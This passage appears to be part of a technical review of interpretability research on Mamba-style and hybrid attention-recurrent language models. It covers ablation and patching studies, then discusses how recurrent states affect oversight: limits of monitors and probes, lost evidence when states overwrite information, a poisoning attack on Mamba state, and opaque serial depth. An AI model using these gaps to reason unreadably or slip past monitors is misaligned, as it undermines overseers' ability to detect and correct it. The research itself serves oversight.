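To choose what to rescale, the study selected 668 of the 768 numbers in layer 20's activations based on how much they varied across texts. It called them "delta-sensitive", although it did not select them by how they responded to changes in the step size. The study then set each one to zero in turn. For 435 of them, this lowered next-token accuracy by more than 2%, and the study multiplied those by 5. It multiplied another 155, whose removal had little effect, by 2. It chose these multipliers by searching for the best accuracy on general text.

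Other interventions make the results hard to interpret:

| Change to layer 20 | Next-token accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the layer's activations | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Setting the delta-sensitive numbers to zero | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| Multiplying the 590 chosen numbers by 5 | 47.0% | 48.5% |

The paper doesn't explain why the starting accuracies differ. Removing the layer's activations and amplifying them both seem to help, though removing them helps far more. The paper treats both results as evidence that the layer is a harmful bottleneck, but this explanation predicts very little because it fits opposite interventions equally well.

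For Mamba, the paper gives an average benchmark improvement of 23.32% but a largest improvement of 17.5%, which is impossible if both use the same scale. The slides describe the 8.27% as a gain in next-token accuracy, which is not the same as following instructions or answering questions correctly.

Even a reliable gain would not show why the rescaling helps. A search over many multipliers can find a useful one without a correct theory of the layer. The comparison with other layers used the same steering strength as layer 20, although each layer might have its own best value. One of the tested models, Hyena, has no step size, so a step-size bias can't explain any gain there. A more direct test would be to lower the bias in layer 20. If the step-size explanation is right, the layer should retain information for longer, and the model should improve more on questions about distant text than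 on questions about recent text.

Stable-Mamba, a modified architecture trained in the same study, scored better than the original on several long-context tests. But it introduced seven changes, including a form of attention and three parallel recurrences with different initial decay rates. The study didn't test them separately, so the improvement may have little to do with the bottleneck.

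## What attention and recurrent layers each do in hybrid models

Most experiments on trained recurrent layers have used models without attention, but many current models combine the two. Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, call hybrids the leading design among the best open-weight models and name Kimi K3 and the Nemotron, Qwen and MiniMax families as examples. A hybrid model stores earlier text in the KV caches of its attention layers and the recurrent states of its other layers, so information from a prompt can reach the answer through either or both.

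### Interleaved and parallel designs

An interleaved hybrid alternates between recurrent layers and attention layers. In Qwen3.5, three Gated DeltaNet layers come before each attention layer, and the 9-billion-parameter version has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, according to *dQwen3.5* (2026). Only the attention layers need a KV cache, so the cache is about a quarter the size it would be if every layer used attention. A parallel hybrid such as Falcon-H1 runs a Mamba-2 path and an attention path side by side in every block and adds their outputs.

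Researchers have used these hybrids most often to study what each kind of layer does:

| Model | Recurrent layer | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | Three recurrent layers, then one attention layer |
| Olmo-Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Three recurrent layers to one attention layer |
| Granite-4.0-H | Mamba-2 | Four attention layers among 40 |
| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 | Four attention layers among 28 that mix tokens |
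| Jamba | Mamba | One attention layer in every eight |
| RecurrentGemma | A gated vector state | Two recurrent layers, then one attention layer with a 2,048-token window |
| Falcon-H1 | Mamba-2 | Both in every block |

The recurrent layers in hybrid models seem to help with distant text, not only recent text. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) converted trained transformers into hybrids by replacing some attention layers with either recurrent layers or sliding-window attention, which sees only recent tokens. The recurrent versions did at least 5.5% better on long-context tests, even when the windows took up two to four times as much memory as the recurrent states. This suggests that a compressed record of the whole text was more useful alongside full attention than an exact record of its latest part.

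### What would count as a division of labour

If damaging the attention layers harms some abilities and spares others, and damaging the recurrent layers does the reverse, the two kinds of layer have different functions. If damaging either kind ruins every ability, the model needs both, but the experiment doesn't show what each one does.

Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "Answer only in French" and a small dictionary with the entry "mango=wood", and then asks for the value of mango. Researchers can intervene in three ways:

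- Removal sets the outputs of all attention layers, or of all recurrent layers, to zero. This also disrupts how the model processes the question.
- A reset lets the model read the instruction and dictionary normally, then empties one store before the question arrives. Every layer still works on the question, so the experiment isolates what each store carries over from the earlier text.
- A swap fills one store with the contents it had on another prompt, such as one that asks for German. If the answer changes to German, that store determined the language.

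### Removing attention

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested three hybrid models on finding a "needle", a specific piece of information hidden in long irrelevant text. The models were RecurrentGemma with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Jamba-Mini-1.6 with 51 billion. Setting all attention outputs to zero while the model generated its answer reduced accuracy to 0% in all three. Repeating the context and the question in the prompt, which helps purely recurrent models, did not restore accuracy.

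They then kept only the heads whose attention was concentrated on the fewest tokens. They report that Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly with five of the 32 heads per layer, although elsewhere they write that accuracy drops to zero with six. Keeping those five heads lowered Jamba's MMLU score by 6 points, while removing all attention lowered it by about 42. On GLUE, a set of simpler language-understanding tasks, removing all attention lowered the score by only 6.6 points. Damaging attention therefore harms retrieval much more than basic language understanding, which is one half of a division of labour between attention and recurrent layers.

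Michalak and Abreu also conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. That doesn't follow, because retrieval could need both kinds of layer and fail when either is missing. One of their own results suggests this. Accuracy in RecurrentGemma-2B rose from 50.3% to 68.8% when they switched attention off while the model read the prompt and back on for the answer. The keys and values that attention used for the answer therefore came from a residual stream to which no attention layer had contributed. Either the recurrent layers had prepared them or the words themselves were enough.

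Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, tested the role of attention by building a hybrid rather than ablating one. They kept the ten attention heads most important for gathering and aggregating information in a transformer with about a billion parameters, and trained recurrent heads to replace the rest. With just these ten heads, 2% of the total, the hybrid recovered over 95% of the transformer's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. The recurrent states could then shrink eightfold with limited loss. Bick and colleagues infer that a large state often compensates for missing retrieval.

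### Removing either kind of layer

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each kind of layer in turn from two small hybrids. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on several benchmarks, including HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing gives 25% on both benchmarks in the table:

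| Model | Removed | Perplexity | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 7.6 | 48.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 recurrent layers | 268,337 | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 attention layers | 625 | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 5.6 | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | All recurrent paths | 295 | 22.4% | 26.5% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | All attention paths | 17.7 | 22.8% | 36.9% |

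MMLU accuracy falls to about chance whether the attention layers or the recurrent layers are removed, so it doesn't show how their roles differ. HellaSwag scores and perplexity worsen more when the recurrent layers are removed.

The perplexity figures for Qwen are weak evidence that its recurrent layers matter more than its attention layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training such models, calls the recurrent layers "the backbone" because removing them multiplies perplexity by about 35,000, compared with 82 for attention. But the first experiment removed three times as many layers, along with their MLPs. Borobia and colleagues therefore removed random sets of layers for comparison. Removing 18 random layers raised perplexity to 1.7 million on average, more than removing the 18 recurrent layers did. Removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average, but almost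 entirely because of one of the five trials, in which the first layer was among those removed. The other four averaged 350, less than the 625 from removing the six attention layers. Mean benchmark accuracy was also nearly the same whether the removed layers were of one kind or random.

The Falcon comparison is fairer because it removes one path from each of the 36 blocks and leaves the MLPs in place. Perplexity still rose 53-fold without the recurrent paths, compared with 3.2-fold without attention. At least in this model, ordinary next-word prediction relies more on recurrence than on attention.

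As a control, Borobia and colleagues removed random layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pure transformer. Removing 6 of its 24 layers multiplied perplexity by about 641,000, compared with 5,400 for the Qwen hybrid. They suggest that in the hybrid, the surviving kind of layer may partly compensate for the missing one. The size of the difference is uncertain because they ran so few trials and the first layer has such a large effect. The comparison also measures general robustness, not what each kind of layer does.

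### Keeping one store and emptying the other

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, found distinct roles for attention and recurrent layers. They had hybrid models read a context, kept only the KV cache or only the recurrent state, and then asked a question. In one task, the model had to return a value from a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries. In another, the context included an instruction to answer in a particular language, and the question was in English. With both the cache and the state kept, all but one of the models in this table scored at least 94% on both tasks. The exception, Jamba2-3B, scored 59% on the dictionary task and 63% on the language task.

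| Model | Dictionary, KV cache only | Dictionary, recurrent state only | Language, KV cache only | Language, recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 0% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 64% | 0% | 1% | 79% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 85% | 0% | 25% | 41% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 94% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Jamba2-3B | 77% | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The recurrent state alone also failed when the dictionary was very short, so lack of space can't explain the zeros. In most models, a persona such as a pirate or a detective, like the language instruction, depended mainly on the recurrent state.

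The KV cache contains the instruction, but the model doesn't follow it when it has only that cache. When Afendulev and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B which language it was supposed to use, the version with only the KV cache named the right language, in English, 90% of the time. With only the recurrent state, the model usually gave the language's name in that language, such as "Français", so the recurrent state also contains the instruction and makes the model follow it.

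To avoid testing a model with an empty store, Afendulev and colleagues also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. The two contexts contained different dictionaries and instructions to answer in different languages. In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, every answer gave the value from the cache's context in the language of the state's context. The same was true of 99% of answers in Falcon-H1-3B but only about 72% in Falcon-H1-34B, which always gave the right value but often in the wrong language.

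In another test, the models were given words such as "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether "sleep" was among them. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B falsely identified 87% of such related words and 10% of unrelated ones as list members, and it recognized 98% of the words that were in the list. With only the KV cache, it made no false identifications but missed 29% of the listed words. The state seems to preserve the general subject of the list better than its exact members. In Qwen3.5-27B, however, the false identification rate for related words was 29% with either the state or the cache.

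### How recurrent layers help attention look things up

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that a lookup also involves the recurrent layers. They worked mainly with Qwen3.5-9B and used a dictionary of eight pairs followed by a question such as "What is the value of mango?"

Zeng and colleagues first cut the network off after successive layers and read out its prediction. Retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer, which they call the reader. They then patched the three recurrent layers just before it, layers 16 to 18. They used two prompts that contained the same dictionary but queried different keys, say banana and ginger, and copied the three layers' output at the last token of the banana prompt into the ginger prompt. The model then gave banana's value in 99% of cases, and the reader's attention moved to banana's entry. Patching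 any other group of recurrent layers had no such effect.

The recurrent layers mainly shape the reader's query rather than its stored keys. Zeng and colleagues tested this by recomputing the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without layers 16 to 18. The right entry still received the most attention on every prompt when the keys were replaced, but on only about half of the prompts when the query was replaced. They call this group of layers the Address block.

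The Address block gets the information it needs from its recurrent state. The researchers ran both prompts up to the second-last token and copied only the recurrent states of the block's three layers from one run to the other. The model then processed the last token of its original prompt, and again it answered the other prompt's question 99% of the time. Copying the input to the three layers at the last token, while leaving their states alone, never changed the answer.

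Granite-4.0-H, which uses Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet, has a similar arrangement. Zeng and colleagues replaced the Address block of a 1-billion-parameter Granite model with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' residual streams. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when the block was missing and 24% when a linear map of each token replaced it. Between the larger models, transfer from Qwen to Granite worked well (94%), but transfer from Granite to Qwen reached only 46%, compared with 75% for the intact model at the same depth.

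### The key handoff

In these dictionaries, the question names the key. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied questions in which the model has to work out the key first. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the answer to "Where is the ball?" depends on Alice, whom the question doesn't mention.

Their experiment moves the residual stream at the last token from one story to another. In the source story, the ball belongs to Alice, and row 14 of the list of facts places her in the office. The receiving story asks about something else. It places Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen (on row 14) and Carol in the hall. Which answer gains probability indicates what the copied vector contained:

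| Content of the copied vector | Answer that gains |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office |
| The key, Alice | Garden |
| The position of the fact | Kitchen |
| None of these | Hall, used as a baseline |

Kale and colleagues repeated this at every layer of twelve models, both transformers and hybrids. The effect of the key always peaked just before one particular layer, then fell across that layer as the effect of the finished answer rose. In the interleaved hybrids, nearly all of this change occurred in attention layers. Nemotron-H's four attention layers accounted for 95% of it, although 24 other layers also mix tokens. Eight heads in the model's last attention layer could reproduce nearly the whole effect.

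To see how the key reached that layer, the researchers took the outputs of selected recurrent layers from a story about Bob and inserted them into a run about Alice. This weakened the lookup of Alice's location and partly redirected it to Bob's. In Nemotron-H, a control set of recurrent layers redirected the lookup almost as much, which makes the redirection weaker evidence. But the control layers left the lookup of Alice nearly intact, so the selected layers appear to carry the information that the attention heads need to find her.

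Attention probably also finds Alice in the first place. In all five interleaved hybrids, a probe's ability to read the key improved most across an attention layer. If so, one attention layer connects the ball with Alice, recurrent layers carry Alice forward, and a later attention layer connects Alice with the garden. Kale and colleagues call this a handoff.

### Is the recurrent state an addressable memory?

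Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the recurrent state of a hybrid does not function as an addressable memory for retrieval, while Zeng and colleagues find that it carries the retrieval target. Both conclusions can be right because the two groups tested the state at different moments and for different content.

In the reset experiment, the model loses either its recurrent state or its KV cache before it reads the question. The state can't yet show that the question will be about "mango", so the experiment tests whether the state can supply the answer, "wood", and it can't. In the patching experiment, the model has already read the question, and both prompts have the same dictionary, so swapping the states changes only which key the model looks for. The recurrent state carries "mango" and the KV cache supplies "wood". A state can carry one key without keeping many pairs apart and selecting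 among them.

This also explains why lookup works with only the KV cache. The recurrent layers start from an empty state, but they still process the question and can build a new query from it.

A second experiment by Kale and colleagues does contradict the strongest version of the claim. Several recurrent layers come after the last attention layer, so any retrieval they do must use their own states. The researchers replaced those states with ones from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places, and changed nothing else. If the layers look up Alice in their states, the model's answer should shift from the garden to the kitchen.

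This is close to a direct test of the associative-memory account. In Nemotron-H, the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" rose in all 200 stories, by a factor of 2.7. Three other hybrids showed smaller effects. When Kale and colleagues rearranged the rows so that Alice's fact had a different position, the answer still depended more on Alice than on the row. So later layers in these models can query the recurrent state by key.

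The effect is too small to overturn the reset results. Under normal conditions it changed the odds but not the model's first choice, because attention had already put the right answer well ahead. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the share of stories in which the state's answer came first rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points in the weakest of the four models. Afendulev and colleagues tested different models and counted only exact answers, so they would have missed a shift in the odds. Repeating their reset on Nemotron-H and measuring the odds would show whether the two findings conflict.

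The ability is also not universal. Three of the seven hybrids in the experiment showed no such effect, and even Nemotron-H showed none when the answers were numbers instead of places. A likely reason for the weakness in hybrids is that attention retrieves well enough during training that the recurrent layers have little need to learn to do so. The recurrent layers' equations are unlikely to be the cause, because purely recurrent models routinely retrieve information from their states.

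### A task that needs both

One can also ask whether combining the two kinds of layer allows a model to do something that neither can do alone. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, constructs such a task, called parity-conditioned retrieval. The model reads a string of n bits and then a position j. It has to combine the bit at that position with the parity of the whole string:

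answer = Y_j ⊕ (Y_1 ⊕ Y_2 ⊕ … ⊕ Y_n)

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In the string 1011, the bit at position 2 is 0. The string has three 1s, so its parity is 1 and the answer is 0 ⊕ 1 = 1.

Steifer proves that one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can solve this without writing intermediate steps. The recurrent layer tracks the parity as the bits arrive. The first attention layer finds the requested position, and the second fetches the bit stored there. Each bit appears twice in the prompt so that a standard Gated DeltaNet can track parity. A Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues could track it with each bit appearing only once.

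An attention-only model of fixed depth and precision can't compute the parity without writing out intermediate steps, and the number of steps grows as a power of the input length. A purely recurrent model has to store the string before it knows which bit it will need, so its state must hold at least n − 1 bits. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't lower this bound, because the model can't recover anything its state didn't store. This argument resembles the counting argument that limits copying.

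An earlier, similar result for Olmo-Hybrid relies on an unproven conjecture about complexity classes. Steifer's proof doesn't need that conjecture, but it does assume that stored numbers are rounded to a fixed precision, except for some sums inside a layer. His result also has little bearing on short texts, because a single Gated DeltaNet head in Qwen3.5 has 16,384 numbers in its state, which gives a purely recurrent model room for strings of many thousands of bits.

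Trained hybrids don't always combine the strengths of attention and recurrent layers. *Retrievit* (2026) compared transformers, purely recurrent models and hybrids, all trained under the same conditions on two artificial retrieval tasks. Hybrids beat both pure types at retrieving information by matching a short sequence of tokens, and needed less data to learn it. At retrieving a token by its position, transformers beat every model with recurrent layers, including the hybrids.

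### Representations shared between languages

Bandarkar and colleagues compared the layers without damaging the model. They gave hybrids and comparable transformers the same sentences in English and 13 other languages and measured how similar each sentence's internal representations were across languages. In transformers, the similarity rises smoothly towards the middle layers and falls again before the output. In hybrids, it changes abruptly around the attention layers, especially the first. Hybrids that use sliding-window attention instead of recurrence don't have these jumps, so the recurrent layers must be involved.

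The role of the first attention layer is less clear. In Qwen3.5, Olmo-Hybrid and Granite, its output was unusually similar across languages, while in two other hybrids it was unusually different. These measurements are observational and don't address which language a model answers in. Bandarkar and colleagues also trained hybrids to imitate a transformer on multilingual text. Every arrangement that began with an attention layer did better than the usual one, which begins with recurrent layers, and the best learned up to 2.5 times as fast. But imitating a transformer may favour early attention, so the result might not hold for hybrids trained from scratch.

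### Damaged pathways and missing functions

As with any ablation, a failure after removal may reflect unusual input to later layers more than a missing function. Zeng and colleagues provide a clear example from the first three recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B:

| Change to the first three layers | Retrieval accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.6 |
| Recurrent block replaced by a linear map of each token | 100% | 44.7 |
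| Recurrent outputs set to zero, MLPs kept | 0% | 1,059 |
| Removed completely | 0% | about 60,000 |

After these layers are removed, a linear map restores retrieval completely, even though it moves no information between tokens. Retrieval therefore depends on these layers for a suitable representation of each word, not for their recurrence, as removal alone would suggest. The perplexity figures also suggest that much of the 35,000-fold increase in Qwen3.5-0.8B could come from disrupting the first few layers and their MLPs, since that experiment removed them too.

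Removing a layer can also make it look less important than it is. Without the Address block, Qwen3.5-9B still answered every question in the main test correctly, although the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Later attention layers retrieved the answer instead. But patching showed that the block normally determines which entry the model retrieves.

Michalak and Abreu acknowledge that every removal distorts all later activations, including the keys and values a model stores. Their GLUE results suggest such distortion, since Jamba did slightly worse with five attention heads per layer than with none. This is hard to explain if removing heads only takes away functions. Swaps are better evidence because they avoid empty stores and zeroed outputs, but they still combine a cache from one prompt with a state from another, which never happens in training.

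Software errors can produce the same illusion. Afendulev and colleagues warn that many public implementations of hybrids ignore a restored recurrent state if the model then receives several tokens at once. The program reports no error, and the model behaves as if the state were empty. In one of their models, restoring the state did not change the output at all until they fed in the question one token at a time. Researchers who don't check for this error could conclude that recurrent states carry no information when the model never received the restored states.

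### Do the roles hold in larger models?

The most consistent finding is that exact retrieval depends on attention. Afendulev and colleagues tested nine hybrids with 3 to 48 billion parameters, and none scored above 2% on a lookup task when it had only its recurrent state. The role of recurrence in following instructions is less consistent. It is as clear in Kimi-Linear-48B as in small models, but in Falcon-H1-34B the recurrent state preserved the language only somewhat better than the KV cache did, and the persona less well (18% against 33%). Falcon's parallel design can't fully explain this, because the 3-billion-parameter Falcon shows the usual pattern. The results for the 27- and 34-billion-parameter models come from a single run each.

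Zeng and colleagues followed the Address block through six sizes of Qwen3.5. They measured how often the model was still right without it, and how often patching it redirected the answer. For the two largest models, they removed or patched several blocks together:

| Model | Accuracy without the Address block | Answers redirected by patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41% | 100% |
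| Qwen3.5-4B | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34% | 75% |

Recurrent layers guide the lookup at every size, but in the two largest models several blocks each guide their own attention layers, so no single block can redirect the lookup. A search for one decisive block would therefore succeed in the 9-billion-parameter model and fail in the 27-billion-parameter one, even though both use recurrence for the same purpose. The last model in the table activates only 3 billion of its parameters for each token and depends on these blocks much more than the 27-billion-parameter model does, so total size doesn't reliably predict how redundant the mechanism is.

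Model size doesn't predict retrieval after the last attention layer either. Kale and colleagues found such retrieval in Nemotron-H but not in that model's 47-billion-parameter version. They also found it in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 but not in the larger Nano-12B-v2, which NVIDIA pruned and retrained to make the 9B model.

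## Whether a fixed-size state makes oversight easier or harder

Whether recurrent layers help or hinder oversight depends partly on who oversees the model. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor with access to the weights can spend weeks on patching experiments. A monitor has to judge every conversation as it happens, with little compute, and an investigator may have only the saved logs.

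The answer also depends on what counts as understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. For a recurrent state, this covers reading what the state contains, predicting how it will affect the model's behaviour, and changing it to get an intended result. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Adding an averaged vector to RWKV's state made the model write in French, although nobody had decoded the state. Conversely, Young's dictionary reconstructed the states of Qwen3.5-4B well, but its entries were poor substitutes for the model's own writes.

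The fair comparison for a state-space model is a transformer of similar ability, studied with equally good tools. People can read the text a transformer produces, but its KV cache is no easier for them to read than a recurrent state.

### What a fixed-size state offers

A fixed-size state limits how much there is to search. In Mamba-2.8b, the recurrent states contain about 5.2 million numbers across 64 layers, however long the text. The cache of a comparable transformer holds about 300 times as many after 10,000 tokens. The number of bits in a fixed-size state also sets a guaranteed upper limit on how much information it can hold.

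The number of entries in a fixed-size state is not the main obstacle to reading it. The fixed size does limit how much information the state can hold, but this guarantee is weak in practice. One layer of Mamba-2 1.3B has room for 16.8 million bits, while a password or a short plan takes a few hundred. In hybrid models, the state is also only part of the record, because exact details mostly stay in the KV cache.

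Linearity is a more substantial advantage, and researchers used it for interpretation well before Mamba. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a recurrent network that predicts text one character at a time. Each character x has its own matrix W and offset b, which update the state h:

h_t = W_(x_t) h_(t−1) + b_(x_t)

The network applies no nonlinear function to the state and computes the scores for the next character as a linear readout of the state plus an offset. Each score is the offset plus an exact sum of contributions from the starting state and the characters so far.

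After "annual reve", for example, the next letter could be "n", for "revenue", or "r", for "reverse". Suppose "reve" adds 3 to the score of "r" and 2 to that of "n", while "annual" adds nothing to "r" and 2 to "n". Then "n" scores higher, 4 to 3, although "reve" alone favours "r". The contributions of "reve" would be the same after any other word, because they depend only on the characters from the start of "reve" onward.

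This clarity came with some loss in predictive performance. At about 1.3 million parameters, the network matched an LSTM on Wikipedia text (1.58 bits per character against 1.59, where lower is better). On a larger collection of text, its best version reached 1.36 bits, while an LSTM of similar size reached 1.1.

Mamba keeps the linear update but loses much of the exactness, because the weights in its implicit attention matrix hold only within one layer and for one particular text. An auditor usually wants to know what the model would have predicted if a word had been different, which these weights alone don't show.

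Another argument that a fixed-size state makes oversight easier is that an experimenter can edit it without first finding all the entries that carry the relevant information, as they would have to in a transformer's cached keys and values. Both kinds of edit persist and can affect later tokens, whereas steering the residual stream usually means intervening again at each token. But editing the state risks disturbing everything else stored in the same numbers, and the change fades as the layer decays or overwrites it. Persistence can also help an attacker; *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* reports that adversarial text can irreversibly overwrite part of what a Mamba model has stored.

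### A memory designed to be legible

One can design a state whose entries have a known meaning instead of decoding a learned state. HiPPO, a 2020 framework that led to models such as S4, does this for a signal that varies over time. Its state contains the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the signal's past, so anyone who knows the basis polynomials can plot that approximation directly from the state. Later state-space models used HiPPO mainly to set their initial weights, and training could then change what the entries meant. Goffinet and colleagues call the resulting states opaque summaries.

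Their *HiPPO Zoo* adds five abilities of modern models to the original framework without giving up its readable format. One extension, Salience HiPPO, lets the input control how much room each moment gets in memory:

s′(t) = g(t) [A s(t) + b f(t)]

Here f is the input signal, s is the state, and the choice of polynomials fixes A and b. The salience g plays a role similar to Mamba's step size, but it is a single number for the whole memory. It sets how fast the memory's internal time runs. If g is 0.1 during ten seconds of filler and 5 during one second of useful input, the filler takes up 1 unit of internal time and the useful input 5, so the memory represents the useful second in much finer detail.

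Goffinet and colleagues trained a model with this memory to copy informative tokens scattered among filler. The salience stayed low during filler and rose sharply at informative tokens. They could also calculate and plot how much weight the memory gave to each part of the past.

All their demonstrations use synthetic tasks, so they don't show that a competitive language model could work this way. The format also makes only part of the memory readable. It shows when a channel's input was high or low, but in a language model that input could be a mixture of features that nobody can name.

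### What it makes harder

A fixed-size state may make oversight harder because it stores information about many tokens in the same numbers. Removing one stored item without affecting the others therefore requires knowing how their keys overlap.

However, features overlap in a transformer's residual stream as well as in a recurrent state, and a cached entry in an upper layer mixes information from several tokens. Overlapping features can also still be read. With their lens, Wang and Reid found intermediate concepts more reliably in Mamba-2's recurrent state than in its residual stream.

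A recurrent state also has no entries labelled by token. A monitor that finds something suspicious in a KV cache can identify the position where it was stored, but a recurrent state holds only the combined result of all writes. An investigator can rebuild the labels by logging every write and applying all later decay and erasure to it, but the log grows with the text, so the record no longer has a fixed size. The labels can also point to the wrong word. In mamba-370m, the write that stores "Lucas" happens at the following word.

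Deletion looks like the most serious problem for investigators, because no analysis of a layer's current state can recover what the layer has overwritten. The text and the weights determine the state, so an investigator who has both can rerun the model and stop just before the deletion. This fails if the session started from a saved state and the text behind that state is gone. A real-time monitor must read the information before it is overwritten. Transformers can also lose information, since services can discard a cache when a conversation ends.

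Finally, the tools for state-space models are less developed than those for transformers. Attribution and attention knockout, for example, needed new derivations for recurrent layers. For any one design, the gap probably reflects how little effort researchers have spent on it, and more work will probably close it. But Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet-2 both changed the update rule, so researchers have to revise tools built on the old equations.

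The gap between recurrent models and transformers may be smallest for everyday monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes used as safety monitors, which often detect problems earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read text. These probes read activations, and recurrent models also have a residual stream. However, access to internals doesn't always help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites studies in which probes did at least as well as text-only monitors, but also one in which methods using internal activations did not improve an automated auditing agent's performance.

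### Opaque serial depth

A separate concern is that a recurrent model could reason at length without writing anything down. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before they answer, and monitors can read these steps. The hope is that a model can't solve hard problems without them, because it can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation between written tokens.

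Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. They define length as circuit depth, which counts only operations that must be done one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at the same time, then two pairs of sums, then the last two totals.

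A system's depth is that of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit in general, so they calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, a transformer, the bound is 11,662 at the maximum text length. For whole families of models, they describe how the bound grows with the number of layers L, the width D and the number of tokens T. With constant factors left out, it grows as follows:

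| System | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers in general | (L + T) log D |
| Latent reasoning with K unwritten steps | K L (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists across sessions | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, the formula in the second row gives about 1.2 million for recurrent layers and about 1,700 for the transformer. This large gap is less of a concern for Mamba, because the formula allows for recurrent layers that must compute their steps one after another, and Mamba's layers don't have to.

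Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, treat Mamba separately because a Mamba layer's retention factors and writes don't depend on its own state. They are all available before the recurrence starts, so two consecutive updates can be merged into one. Suppose the first multiplies the state by 0.9 and adds 1, and the second multiplies it by 0.5 and adds 2. Together they multiply the original state by 0.45 and add 2.5. Neighbouring pairs of updates can be merged simultaneously, then pairs of merged updates, and so on, which takes 17 rounds for 100,000 tokens. A transformer's attention also needs 17 rounds of addition to sum over that many tokens.

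Sheffield and colleagues conclude that Mamba has only moderately greater depth than a comparable transformer, even when it runs one token at a time. Depth depends on the shallowest circuit, not on how the software runs, so this is consistent with the general bound. DeltaNet's updates can also be merged, but this requires multiplying matrices, so its increase in depth is somewhat larger. A nonlinear update like Mishra and colleagues' can't be merged this way.

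The same property underlies Merrill and colleagues' result on state tracking. A shallow circuit can reproduce Mamba, so the model can't do long serial computation in its state and probably can't follow every sequence of swaps. Adding nonlinear updates to improve state tracking may therefore also increase opaque serial depth. The trade-off isn't strict, since negative eigenvalues improve DeltaNet's state tracking and still allow updates to merge.

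### Why a recurrent state is not latent reasoning

In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal activations back as input instead of writing a token. Coconut, a well-known example, passes the final layer's activations back to the first layer. Every unwritten step therefore adds a complete pass through the network. Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

depth ≈ L (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

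A model with 60 layers and a width of 4,096 that processes a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 4,900. If it took 1,000 latent steps, its depth would be about 4.9 million. Reportedly, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000.

In Mamba, the state of layer 10 can influence layer 10 and higher layers at later tokens, but not lower layers. A result from the last layer can reach the first only if the model outputs a token. Transformers have the same limit, and they can also carry unwritten information forward, because layer 10 can use what it stored in the KV cache at earlier tokens. Replacing attention with a linear recurrence changes how the model stores that information, but it doesn't create a route back to the lower layers.

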